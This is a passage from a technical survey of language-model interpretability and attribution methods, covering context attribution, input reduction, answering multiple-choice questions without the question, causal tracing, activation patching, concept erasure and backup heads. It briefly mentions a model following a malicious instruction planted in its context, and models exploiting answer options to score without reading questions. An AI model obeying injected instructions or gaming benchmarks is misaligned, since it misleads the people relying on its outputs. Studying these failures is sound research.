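| Method | Runs for 98 sentences |
|---|---|
| ContextCite | 32 |
| Leave-one-out | 99 |
| Removing every pair | 4,753 |
| Shapley values from 100 random orders | About 9,700 |
| Exact Shapley values | About 3 × 10²⁹ |

The fitted model does better than leave-one-out on the flight example, but it still misrepresents the redundancy between the documents. When it is fitted to all four combinations with no penalty, each document gets a weight of 2.2. The model then predicts a probability of 0.96 with both documents, 0.75 with one and 0.25 with neither, while the true values are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1. It correctly identifies both documents as relevant, but wrongly predicts that deleting one of them would lower the probability.

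More copies make this worse. If ten sentences all gave the departure time, random removal would delete all ten only once in 1,024 runs on average, so 32 runs would have about a 3% chance of including a prompt without the fact. All ten sentences would probably look irrelevant, although exact Shapley values would give each 0.08.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the rankings in two ways. The *top-k drop* is the fall in the log-probability of the response after removing the $k$ highest-ranked sentences. The *linear datamodeling score* (LDS) is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual effects of random removals. On three datasets with two models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, ContextCite with 32 runs matched or beat leave-one-out and rankings based on attention, gradients and similarity of meaning. Attention did nearly as well as ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but poorly on Phi-3-mini. When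 the model followed a malicious instruction planted in the context, ContextCite ranked that instruction first more than 95% of the time.

### Newer methods, and facts the model already knows

Much of the later work tries to reduce the computation required. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) notes that attention has had mixed results for attribution and proposes accounting for the different roles of attention heads.

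Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, estimate leave-one-out scores without removing each token in turn. They assign every token a removal level from 0 (fully present) to 1 (removed) and measure how the output responds to small changes in all the levels at once, made in random directions. From these responses, they estimate the effect of setting any single token's level to 1. For an error of $\varepsilon$, the method needs on the order of $\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}/\varepsilon$ model evaluations, however long the prompt is. Ignoring the unknown constant factor, an error of 0.01 would take about 215 evaluations.

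The guarantee holds only if the output is *stable*, meaning roughly that the effects of many dials acting together are small. Liaw and colleagues found behavior consistent with this on a small retrieval task with Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model. They also note that there is no agreed way to turn a token partly off. They do this by reducing the attention the token receives, and the output may not be stable with other versions of the dial. Even a perfect estimate would give both copies of the departure time a score of zero.

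The second copy of a fact may also be in the model's weights, where no edit to the prompt can remove it. If the weights already stored the departure time, the model would answer "6:40" with probability 0.9 even from an empty prompt, and the email's Shapley value would also be 0. In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and two Qwen3 models on cybersecurity documents to create this situation. They compared scores before and after fine-tuning, using questions that came with six passages, three from those documents and three from documents outside the fine-tuning set.

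Trinh and colleagues tested ContextCite, AttriBoT (a fast approximation of leave-one-out), TracLLM (a search that uses similar scores) and TokenShapley. *TokenShapley* (2025) applies Shapley values to single context tokens, but they say it works from the model's internal representations rather than the probability of the response. Scores from the other three methods shifted downward after fine-tuning. For all four methods, agreement between the rankings before and after fine-tuning ranged from 0.34 to 0.56, where 1 means identical.

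Trinh and colleagues count this as a failure, since a passage that supports the answer still supports it after fine-tuning. That seems too strict for a causal measure. If the model can now answer without the passage, removing it has less effect, so the score should fall. But the result does mean that a passage with a low score may still be relevant. Trinh and colleagues also used the scores to sort passages by whether the model had already learned them, but the best accuracy was 0.52, with 0.5 expected from guessing.

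The usual accuracy tests also favor methods that resemble the tests. ContextCite had an LDS of 0.87 on HotpotQA with Llama 3 8B, compared with 0.12 for TokenShapley, but LDS measures how well a method predicts the effects of random removals, which is what ContextCite learns to do. Similarly, no method can beat exact leave-one-out on a top-1 drop test, because leave-one-out ranks sentences by that drop. Yet on TyDi QA with Llama 3 8B, removing the first choice of AttriBoT, which approximates leave-one-out, lowered the log-probability by only 39, while removing ContextCite's lowered it by 64. With Qwen3-8B, the drops were 100 for AttriBoT and 62 for ContextCite. If both methods scored the same responses, AttriBoT's approximations must have distorted its ranking on Llama.

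Trinh and colleagues propose testing with answer accuracy instead. They measure how much of the context's benefit remains when the model sees only the top-ranked passages, and how much is lost when those passages are removed. TracLLM did best in seven of nine comparisons. The Llama results look fragile, though, because every score for three of the four methods is a multiple of one eighth, which suggests that the full context produced a net gain of only eight correct answers.

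### Questions cut to one or two words

Leave-one-out stops after one removal, but Feng and colleagues kept removing the least important word for as long as the model's answer stayed the same. They called this *input reduction* and applied it to three small models, each trained for a single task. For reading comprehension (SQuAD) and questions about images (VQA), they removed words from the question and left the paragraph or image intact. For natural language inference (SNLI), they removed words from the second sentence and left the first intact.

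The shortened texts averaged 2.27 words on SQuAD, 1.50 on SNLI and 2.30 on VQA, and the models' confidence stayed similar to their confidence on the originals. In one example, "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" became "did". The model still picked out the correct phrase from the paragraph, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. When people answered the shortened questions, their scores fell from 80.6 to 31.7 on SQuAD and from 76.1 to 40.6 on VQA.

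These results don't show that the model used only "did" when given the full question. The procedure searches for cuts that preserve the answer, and the paragraph remained in the input. Given an empty question, a model might output the phrase in the paragraph most likely to be an answer, which could also be the correct one.

The model's confidence is harder to justify in a second example. The paragraph said where two football teams had practiced, and the question was "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" The first word removed was "Broncos". Without it, the question didn't identify a team, but confidence stayed near 0.9 as more words were removed, until only "Where did practice Super?" was left. Replacing "Broncos" with "Panthers", the other team, would have tested directly whether the model was using the name.

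Feng and colleagues also found that word-importance rankings were unstable. In a question about who won a free advertisement, "advertisement" went from most to least important when they removed one unimportant word. When they trained the models to be uncertain about shortened inputs, the average length of shortened SQuAD questions rose to 4.97 words, and accuracy on normal questions barely changed. So part of the original result came from the models' misplaced confidence on strange inputs, which their original training did nothing to discourage.

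### Multiple-choice answers without the question

With language models, researchers have more often removed the whole question. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, gave four open models only the answer options from three benchmarks, after a few worked examples in the same format. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, accuracy was higher than always choosing the most common letter would give, by as much as 0.33. The highest accuracy was 0.585, for LLaMA-2 70B on HellaSwag. People wrote the correct options in HellaSwag and a model wrote the wrong ones, so differences in style may have revealed the correct ones.

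Balepur and colleagues tested for memorized answers by giving the question with blank or identical options, so that only a model that remembered the correct letter could succeed. Accuracy rarely rose above the baseline. This is stronger evidence against memorized letters than against memorized answer text, since a model that remembered only the text would also fail.

Models may also work out the missing question from the options. When asked to write a question that fitted the options and then answer it, the models did about as well as they had when given the options alone. On the ARC science questions, LLaMA chose the right option and wrote an answerable question in 43 cases. In 42% of these, its question meant the same as the original.

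Newer models can still answer some multiple-choice questions from the options alone. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, tested twelve models, and GPT-5 scored 0.557 on ARC without seeing the questions. Reasoning before answering improved accuracy in 15 of 36 combinations of model and benchmark when the question was removed, and in at least 25 when it was included. In their written reasoning, models sometimes used shallow cues, such as choosing the one option that didn't belong in a kitchen, but they also recalled facts, eliminated false options and guessed the missing question. On ARC, the guessed question matched the original 83% of the time when the model went on to answer correctly, and 9% of the time when it answered wrongly. These findings about strategies assume that the written reasoning reflects how the model chose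 its answer, and Balepur and colleagues treat that reasoning as only soft evidence.

A high score without the question therefore shows that the options were enough to find the answer, not that the model ignores the question when it has one. On ARC and MMLU, accuracy was much higher with the question. But on the graduate-level Super GPQA benchmark, some models scored about the same with or without it unless they reasoned first, so their ordinary scores there may depend little on the questions.

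Removing the options instead has a large effect too. *From Small to Large* (2026) reports that scores on 2,576 medical questions fell by 31.3 percentage points when models had to answer in their own words. Blind guessing on a four-option test adds at most 25 points, so guessing alone doesn't explain the whole fall. Models may also eliminate bad options or recognize answers they can't recall, and grading free text may be stricter. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025), which compared 27 models on 15 benchmarks, found that large models benefited from the options when they could reason after seeing them. Multiple-choice scores remained a good guide to free-text performance when models reasoned only before seeing the options.

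### The hole in the prompt

All these results face the same objection. A prompt with a missing piece is an off-distribution input, so a changed answer may reflect the gap itself instead of the lost information. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) argue in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* that the removal certainly caused the change in any particular model, but that training taught the model nothing about such inputs, so its response may depend on arbitrary factors such as its random starting weights. In their example, a BERT model learns to classify single words as positive or negative. Masking the word leaves only the mask token, which never appeared in that training, yet every word's importance score depends on the model's response to it.

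How serious this is depends partly on the method. Leave-one-out removes one element at a time, ContextCite removes about half the context in every run, and computing Shapley values includes running prompts with almost everything removed. Removing whole sentences at least leaves grammatical text. It also matters what replaces the removed text. Here are four ways to remove "20" from "What is 50 times 20?".

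| Method | New prompt | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | What is 50 times? | Can leave a malformed sentence |
| Mask token | What is 50 times MASK? | Many models never trained on such a token |
| Neutral filler | What is 50 times (spaces)? | May look like a blank to fill in |
| Plausible replacement | What is 50 times 12? | Brings in new content, here with a new answer |

Cohen-Wang and colleagues delete prompt elements outright, but call this a design choice. *DMDIntel* (2026) replaces them with spaces. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) uses mask tokens and claims that they cancel a word's meaning without creating off-distribution artifacts. That is plausible for BERT, which was trained to fill in masked words, but not for a model trained only to predict the next token.

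*Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models* (2023) describes a dilemma with plausible replacement. One can choose the new word to fit the remaining text or draw it independently. If "Paris" is removed from "Paris, the capital of France", a generator that reads the rest will probably put "Paris" back, and the word will look unimportant. An independent draw might produce "Tuesday, the capital of France", which is off-distribution again.

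Hase and colleagues compared five ways of removing tokens from the inputs of BERT and RoBERTa text classifiers, with 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens removed at random. Substituting mask tokens or blocking attention to the removed tokens reduced accuracy the least. Deletion was up to 4.7 points worse than blocking attention, and setting embeddings to zero was up to 10.5 points worse than mask tokens. Replacing tokens with plausible alternatives was often more than 10 points worse than the best method. Hase and colleagues treat lower accuracy as a sign that inputs are more off-distribution, but this is doubtful for replacement, because changing "wonderful" to "tedious" in a film review ought to change the label.

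Their remedy was to train the models on both complete inputs and inputs with parts removed. This raised accuracy on the incomplete inputs by up to 22.9 points, lowered it on normal inputs by 0.7 points and almost eliminated the differences between removal methods. It also changed which explanations looked best. On SNLI, the explanation method Anchors had found more sufficient sets of words than LIME, but LIME did better on the models trained this way. Users of a finished commercial model can't retrain it, so they mostly can't use this remedy.

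Less direct evidence exists on how the choice of filler changes the ranking of prompt elements. Working only with images, Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, replaced parts of each image with realistic content instead of gray patches or blur, and three attribution methods became more accurate and less sensitive to their settings. For language models, *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) warns that results depend on the removal method and that comparisons should use the same one throughout.

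One can still estimate how much the gap left by a deletion contributes by removing unimportant text of similar length, as Han and colleagues did when they masked a neighboring word. If deleting the sentence with the departure time lowers the probability by 0.60, and deleting irrelevant sentences of the same length lowers it by 0.05 on average, the gap probably explains little of the drop. Repeating the comparison with a second kind of removal, such as replacing the sentence with a neutral one, would show whether the ranking depends on the filler.

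## Noise and replacement in embeddings and activations

Deleting "20" from the prompt "What is 50 times 20?" removes everything about that number at once, but a researcher can alter the values in its embedding, $e_{20}$, by any amount, however small.

| Change | New embedding | Intended result |
|---|---|---|
| Graded noise | $e_{20} + \epsilon$ | Blurs the token, more so with larger noise |
| Averaging | $\bar{e}$ | Removes what distinguishes "20" from other tokens |
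| Interpolation | $(1-\alpha)\,e_{20} + \alpha\,e_{10}$ | Moves gradually from "20" to "10" |
| Removal of one direction | $e_{20} - (u \cdot e_{20})\,u$ | Removes one feature and keeps the rest |

Here $\epsilon$ is a list of random numbers, $\bar{e}$ is the average embedding of many tokens, $\alpha$ runs from 0 to 1, and $u$ is a vector of length 1.

Suppose embeddings had only two components, with (3, 1) for "20" and (1, 3) for "10". The halfway point is (2, 2), and removing the direction of the first component from "20" leaves (0, 1). Neither result has to be the embedding of any token. The halfway point is not the embedding of "15", and a model might treat it as "20", as "10", or as neither. Interpolation can show how far an embedding must move before the answer changes, but the points along the way don't correspond to any rewording of the prompt.

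The same operations work on activations in later layers, and a researcher can also average attention. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), which studies how models recover from corrupted inputs, makes chosen attention heads attend equally to every token up to the current one.

### Causal tracing

The best-known use of noise is *causal tracing*. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used it in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* to find where GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) recalls facts. The method runs the model three times on a prompt like "The Space Needle is in downtown".

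1. In the clean run, the researcher saves every activation and records the probability of "Seattle", $P$.
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens ("Space Needle") and records the lower probability, $P_*$.
3. In the restoration run, the researcher adds the noise again but overwrites one activation, at one token and one layer, with its saved value. The later layers then compute as usual and give a third probability, $P_{*,\text{restored}}$.

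The effects are

$$\text{total effect} = P - P_* \qquad\qquad \text{indirect effect} = P_{*,\text{restored}} - P_*$$

In an invented example, the output's probability is 0.90 in the clean run, 0.20 in the corrupted run and 0.55 after one activation is restored, so the total effect is 0.70 and the indirect effect is 0.35. Restoring that activation recovers half of the lost probability, but other activations don't necessarily account for the other half. Neighboring layers contain much of the same information, so their indirect effects can add up to more than 0.70. Because of interaction, putting the noisy activation into the clean run may not lower the probability by 0.35.

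Meng and colleagues averaged results across 1,000 prompts that GPT-2 XL completed correctly, with ten noise samples for each. The noise lowered the mean probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.47%, and they report a total effect of 18.6 points. Restoring one activation at the subject's last token raised that probability most around layer 15 of 48, by 8.7 points. However, an appendix lists the restored probability there as 15.0%, a gain of only 6.5 points. The appendix lists the same 15.0% for restoring the feed-forward updates, and that figure matches the main text, so the one for single activations may be an error.

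Restoring activations in the last layers at the prompt's last token also had a strong effect, which was expected because the model's output is computed from there, but the effect at the subject was a surprise. To find which updates produced it, Meng and colleagues restored the updates of ten neighboring layers together, because restoring those of a single layer had negligible effects. At the subject's last token, restoring feed-forward updates had a peak effect of 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention updates. Restoring an early activation lost its effect when they froze the later feed-forward updates at their noisy values. They concluded that feed-forward layers in the middle of the model retrieve facts about the subject, and that attention then copies the result to the end of the prompt.

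Some prompts differ from the average. For "Windows Media Player", restoring "Windows" mattered but restoring "Player" didn't, presumably because the first word is enough to identify Microsoft. But Meng and colleagues also found the general pattern in GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, and *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports similar early and late sites in four models that fill in masked tokens instead of generating text from left to right.

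### How much noise

Meng and colleagues set the standard deviation of the noise to three times that of the embeddings, $\nu = 3\sigma$. When they used $\nu = \sigma$, the total effects became very small. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that with noise only slightly below the usual level, the model can still find the right completion.

A rough calculation suggests why. GPT-2 XL's embeddings have 1,600 numbers each. If the embeddings were independent random vectors, two tokens would lie about $\sqrt{2 \times 1600}\,\sigma \approx 57\sigma$ apart. The noise would have to move an embedding more than 28σ towards another token to bring it closer to that token than to its own, but it typically moves an embedding only about 3σ along any one line. Real embeddings are more clustered, but a noisy "Needle" probably still lies closer to "Needle" than to any other token.

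If so, the noise moves the word's embedding about 120σ in total, mostly in directions unrelated to other words, but doesn't erase the word. The model would then be failing because it never learned to process such inputs, and the total effect would partly measure its tolerance for noise. Adding the same noise to less important words, such as "is in", would show how much of the fall comes from noise alone.

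### Replacing a token with a matched one

A researcher can avoid strange embeddings by using the embeddings of real alternative text instead of adding noise. For example, "The Eiffel Tower is in" becomes "The Colosseum is in", or "20" becomes "10". The two versions must have the same number of tokens so that their activations line up. Zhang and Nanda compare the two methods in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*.

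On 145 pairs of factual prompts, noise reproduced the peak in GPT-2 XL's feed-forward layers near layer 16, but replacement produced no clear peak there. The maximum was two to five times higher with noise than with replacement. On some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, however, replacement gave the sharper peak, so noise doesn't always exaggerate the result.

Some of the sharpness also comes from restoring several layers together. For windows of 3, 5 and 10 layers, the peak effect was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the sum of the effects of restoring the same layers one at a time. Zhang and Nanda suggest that a window may block corrupted information more completely, or that its layers together do something that none can do alone. The 6.6 points that Meng and colleagues found for ten feed-forward layers are therefore a joint effect and are weak evidence about any single layer.

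The two methods also disagreed about attention heads. The task was to complete sentences like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Earlier researchers had identified the heads GPT-2 small uses for this. *Name movers* copy the correct name to the output, *S-inhibition heads* turn the name movers' attention away from the repeated name, and *negative name movers* lower the correct name's score. Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second "John", restored each head in turn over 500 prompts, and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean.

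| Known heads | Replacement, probability | Noise, probability | Replacement, logit difference | Noise, logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| S-inhibition heads | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Negative name movers | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |

With logit difference as the measure, noise and replacement found equal numbers of these three kinds of head, but the full sets of detected heads differed.

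Measuring effects by probability failed to detect a negative name mover because probability can't fall below zero. After replacement, the right name had a mean probability of only 0.03, so restoring such a head could lower it by at most 0.03. Detection required a fall of about 0.027, and the missed head lowered it by 0.022. Logit difference has no such floor. The choice of measure also affects whether the subject's last token or its middle tokens appear to matter more in GPT-2 XL. With noise, restoring the last token had 1.74 times the total effect of restoring the middle tokens when measured by probability, but 0.77 times when measured by logit difference.

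Zhang and Nanda also looked for signs that noise disrupts the heads themselves. On clean prompts, the name movers gave an average of 0.58 of their attention to the correct name. Replacement preserved this pattern with the names swapped, but noise split the attention between the two names (0.26 and 0.21). Restoring the S-inhibition heads recovered the whole logit difference after replacement (1.04, where 1 is full recovery) but only 0.49 after noise. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative, but it fits the view that noise breaks parts of the mechanism besides the one under study. They recommend using replacement wherever a matched token exists and measuring the effect by logit difference.

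Replacement only tests what differs between the two prompts, so replacing "20" with "10" won't find a component that responds equally to any number. The results also depend on which position is corrupted. Corrupting the second "John" missed most of the name movers, but corrupting the two names in the opening clause revealed all three under nearly every method.

### Separating an answer from its label

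Copying activations between prompts can also test whether a model represents an answer separately from the words it uses to express it. Tao, Chen and Liu (2024), in *Inference and Verbalization Functions During In-Context Learning*, used prompts that contain several solved problems followed by a new one. In the natural language inference problems, the usual labels were "true" and "false", but any two words can replace them as long as the solved problems make their meaning clear. Using "cat" for true and "dog" for false, for example, changes only the labels.

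Suppose one prompt uses "true" and "false" as labels, and the model answers "true". Another uses "cat" and "dog" and ends with a different problem, and the model answers "dog". The researcher copies the last token's activation at one layer from the first prompt's run into the second's. If this activation contains the answer in a form that doesn't depend on the label words, the output should become "cat", which neither prompt gives by itself. The table shows what usually happened in Gemma-7B, an open model from 2024.

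| Layer of the copied activation | Usual output | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1–17 | dog | The activation has no usable answer yet |
| 18–20 | cat | The answer is there, but not yet as a label word |
| 21–27 | true | The activation already has the first prompt's label word |

In layers 18 to 20, the output changed to "cat", or its equivalent for other labels, in at least 70% of cases for nearly every set of labels. If the copied activation had only erased the answer, and the model had then picked one of the two labels at random, the rate would have been about 50%, so 70% is a fairly modest increase over that. Tao and colleagues found similar patterns in three other models, including Llama-3.1-70B, and for sentiment in film reviews. They mostly left out settings where the model's accuracy was 0.7 or lower.

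Tao and colleagues also tested another possible explanation, that the copied activation contained the whole problem and the later layers solved it again. They gave the first prompt a different task, such as telling government documents from fiction, and kept inference as the second prompt's task. Both tasks used the labels "true" and "false". If the later layers had solved the problem again as inference, the output would have matched the first prompt's answer only about half the time. It matched clearly more often, and in all but one setting the higher match rate began before the layers in which the label words take over. So the activation already contained an answer to the first prompt's task, though Tao and colleagues consider this evidence weaker because the rates varied between tasks.

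The separation was less clean for news topics, which had four labels. The model sometimes output a word that neither prompt offered as a label, such as "science" for the category usually labeled "sci/tech". It probably stored the answer in a form close to the ordinary words for the topic rather than one independent of wording.

Tao and colleagues use the term "inference function" without claiming that the model really performs inference on inference problems. The model may answer "true" because the two sentences share many words, and that answer would transfer to "cat" just as well. The experiment supports a separation between answers and labels, even if the answer itself comes from surface structure.

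### Removing a concept's direction

Exchanging activations changes everything in which the two prompts differ. To test one concept, a researcher can instead try to remove only that concept. A probe can find information in a model's activations but can't show whether the model uses it. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) therefore proposed removing the information and measuring how much worse the model does its task. In tests on BERT with properties such as parts of speech, how well a probe could detect a property did not correlate with how much removing it affected performance.

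*LEACE* (2023) gives a formula for the smallest change that removes a concept in the linear sense. If $x$ is an activation and $z$ is the concept's value, the version that knows $z$ for each input is

$$x' = x - \Sigma_{xz}\,\Sigma_{zz}^{+}\,\big(z - E[z]\big)$$

where $\Sigma_{xz}$ is the covariance between activations and concept, and $\Sigma_{zz}^{+}$ is the (pseudo)inverse of the concept's own variance. When $z$ is 0 or 1, their product is the difference between the two groups' average activations. Suppose multiplication questions average (3, 1), addition questions average (1, 1), and both are equally common. The difference is (2, 0), so the formula subtracts (1, 0) from every multiplication activation and adds (1, 0) to every addition activation. Both groups then average (2, 1).

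The standard version doesn't need to know which group an input belongs to. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) writes it as

$$x' = x - \Sigma^{1/2} P\, \Sigma^{+1/2}\,(x - \mu)$$

where $\mu$ is the mean activation and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the activations. Reading from the right, one rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, uses $P$ to pick out the part related to the concept, scales that part back and subtracts it. For a concept with two values, this removes at most one direction.

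Afterwards, under the usual convex losses, no linear classifier can predict the concept with a lower average loss than one that ignores the activation. This property, called *linear guardedness*, still allows a linear score to partly separate the groups. Suppose that along some direction every activation in one group is 0, while in the other three quarters are 1 and a quarter are −3. Both groups average 0, so linear guardedness holds. But a cutoff at 0.5 would classify all of the first group and three quarters of the second correctly, and AUROC would be 0.75. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* also notes that equal averages don't make every linear score uninformative by AUROC. Later layers are nonlinear and could in principle use what remains, so an unchanged answer doesn't prove that the model never used the concept.

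A changed answer is also ambiguous, because a direction may not match a single concept. If the multiplication questions were longer on average than the addition questions, the difference between the groups would include length, and removing that direction would affect both length and operation. Researchers can check for this by matching the groups on length. They can also remove a random direction to see whether any removal of that size would change the answer.

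*Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) describes two other methods, RLACE and SPLINCE. RLACE chooses which directions to remove by training a classifier to recover the concept while training the edit to prevent this. SPLINCE removes the activation's covariance with the concept but preserves its covariance with the task's label. This may protect useful information, but it makes SPLINCE awkward for testing whether the model uses the concept, because it keeps some of what the task might depend on.

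### A patch that works through a dormant direction

Patching can also target a single direction. If $v$ is a direction of length 1, the researcher changes only the part of the activation $h$ that lies along $v$, giving it the value from another run with activation $h'$:

$$h_{\text{patched}} = h + (v\cdot h' - v\cdot h)\,v$$

Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds $v$ by adjusting it until the patch gives the output the researcher wants. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argue in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that such a patch can succeed along a direction the model doesn't normally use.

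They illustrate this with a tiny network that copies its input $x$ by computing three hidden values, $h = (x, 0, x)$, and outputting $2h_2 + h_3$. The first value is not connected to the output. The second is *dormant*, meaning that it is always 0 but would affect the output if it changed. Only the third passes the input on to the output. An input of 1 gives hidden values (1, 0, 1), and an input of 5 gives (5, 0, 5). Patching (1, 0, 1) from (5, 0, 5) along the direction halfway between the first two values, $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, gives (3, 2, 1), so the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

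The patch worked perfectly, but the value that normally carries the signal stayed at 1. The patch took the difference between the inputs from the disconnected value and moved part of it into the dormant one. A researcher who saw only the outputs would conclude that the network stores its input in $v$.

Makelov and colleagues looked for the same thing in GPT-2 small, using sentences about Mary and John in which the model has to keep track of which name came first. They used DAS to find a direction for name order inside feed-forward layer 8, and another in the activation after that layer. The feed-forward layer computes 3,072 numbers and compresses them to 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on its output. They then removed the disconnected part of each direction and patched again. The fall in the table is the average percentage by which the patch lowered the logit difference between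 the right name and the wrong one.

| What they patched | Fall in logit difference | Answers changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole feed-forward layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the feed-forward layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction, disconnected part removed | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Direction in the activation after layer 8 | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction, disconnected part removed | 127.5% | 63.1% |

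Patching one direction in the feed-forward layer had a larger effect than patching the whole layer, but removing the disconnected part of that direction eliminated most of the effect. The direction in the activation after the layer kept most of its effect after the same removal, so Makelov and colleagues accept it as a real representation of name order.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who helped develop DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They say good directions would fail the test too. In the tiny network, the third hidden value is plainly the right one. But when they split its direction into a part that affects the output and a part that doesn't, patching with only the first part raised the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5.

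That calculation leaves out a rescaling step. The part they kept, (0, 0.4, 0.2), has a length of only 0.45, but patching along a direction requires a vector of length 1. After rescaling, the patched values are (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 2 × 1.6 + 1.8 = 5. Wu and colleagues state in a footnote that rescaling would make the problem worse, but here it removes the problem. Rescaling doesn't make the test reliable, though, because the misleading direction then passes too. The network has one output, so only one direction affects that output, and both splits lead to that direction. The tiny network therefore can't show whether the test works in GPT-2.

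Wu and colleagues have a stronger objection to the GPT-2 result. The patch in the feed-forward layer changed only 4.2% of answers, in a model that gets more than 90% of these sentences right, and they interpret this as a failure to find anything. They add that the logit difference can halve while the output barely changes, as when a probability goes from 0.505 to 0.5025. But GPT-2 starts much further from even odds, with an average logit difference of about 3.5, or odds of 33 to 1 for the right name. A fall of 46.7% would reduce those odds to about 6.5 to 1. Makelov and colleagues note that three components with an effect this large would together change the answer.

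Wu and colleagues repeated the search and also found the order of the names in the activation after layer 8, where about 70% of patches gave the expected answer, but hardly at all inside the feed-forward layer, where 4% did. Wu and colleagues regard dormant directions as facts about how a network represents things. Makelov and colleagues want to know what the model uses on ordinary inputs, and a patch that changes the answer is not enough to show that. For example, if a patch along a supposed "sentence pattern" direction turned "1000" into "500", one would still have to check that the direction matters without the patch.

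Makelov and colleagues also tested factual recall by fitting a separate direction to each pair of facts in GPT-2 XL. Wu and colleagues criticize this because a direction fitted to one pair may simply return that pair's answer. Any learned direction should be tested on new examples. A 2023 study found that editing a layer's weights can change a fact whether or not causal tracing had located the fact there. This was a problem for causal tracing, and Makelov and colleagues use dormant directions to explain it.

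### Activations that no prompt produces

Dormant directions are one way a patch can move activations outside their ordinary range. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, argue that interventions usually move activations outside this range. Suppose natural activations fill a circle of radius 1. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) lie on its edge, but taking the first number from one and the second from the other gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from the center. They prove that some such combination exists for nearly every shape, except a box lined up with the axes.

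They then measured three common methods, including a version of DAS, and found that all three shifted activations away from their natural distribution. If a claim concerns only the output, a shift in directions that don't affect later layers is harmless. Other shifts can activate units that are normally inactive. Grant and colleagues built a small network by hand in which a positive score means class A. Adding the average difference between the classes to an activation from class B makes the score positive. But in one of the two cases, the whole score comes from a unit that no natural activation turns on.

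Averaging isn't safe either, because the average of two natural activations can behave unlike both. In the same network, the class A activations are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), with scores of 0.25 and 0.5. Their average, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), scores 0, so it no longer counts as class A.

An off-distribution patch can also look harmless in one context and change the answer in another. Grant and colleagues recommend testing patches in several contexts and reporting how far they move activations. They also trained DAS with a penalty that pulls patched activations towards the average of natural activations with the same intended values. In a small artificial task, the penalty reduced the distance between the patched and natural distributions from 0.032 to 0.007, and about 99.9% of the patches still gave the expected answer. Small penalties also reduced the distance in a 7-billion-parameter Llama-based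 model without lowering accuracy. But a patch can still turn on a silent unit when the distance is smaller, and Grant and colleagues have no general way to tell harmful shifts from harmless ones.

### Backup components

The compensation that can hide a disabled head's importance also happens between whole layers. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers disable one layer of attention heads, a later layer appears to take over its function. This resembles the prompt with two copies of a flight's departure time, except that the later layer may start performing the function only after the earlier one is disabled.

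Suppose a head normally adds 2 to the logit of "1000", but disabling it lowers the logit by only 0.5 because other components make up the remaining 1.5. A researcher who measured only the change in output would see a quarter of the head's usual contribution. The head's direct contribution to the logit and the total effect of disabling it are both legitimate measures of importance, but *The Hydra Effect* found them much less correlated than one would expect.

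*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured this for individual heads in Pythia-1B, an open model, on a million tokens of its training data. To avoid counting noise as repair, it used only the 2% of tokens on which each head contributed most. Many heads in the later layers had backups, but the compensation was incomplete and varied from case to case, so no fixed factor can correct a small effect. Measuring a head's direct contribution before disabling it can show whether a small effect is due to backups, and disabling the suspected backups together with the head can identify them.

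## Changes of wording and speaker tested on confidence

Confidence needs to be tested separately from the answer, because an edit to the prompt can change either one without changing the other. For example, a model's answer can change while its confidence stays at 95%.

In such a test, a researcher can change the question, the answer the model rates, the request for confidence, or the speaker who supposedly gave the answer.

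| What changes | Before | After | Should confidence change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question (reworded) | What is 50 times 20? | How much is 20 multiplied by 50? | No |
| Answer being rated | 1000 | 500 | Yes |
| Request for confidence | How sure are you, from 0 to 100%? | How likely is the answer to be correct, from 0 to 10? | No, after rescaling |
| Speaker | "1000" is in the model's turn | "1000" is in the user's turn | No |

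Several of the experiments below change more than one of these at once.

### Rewording the request

Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, tested ten ways of estimating confidence on eleven models, including GPT-4o and versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5. They kept each factual question fixed and worded the instruction to answer it in ten ways, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question". Their robustness score is

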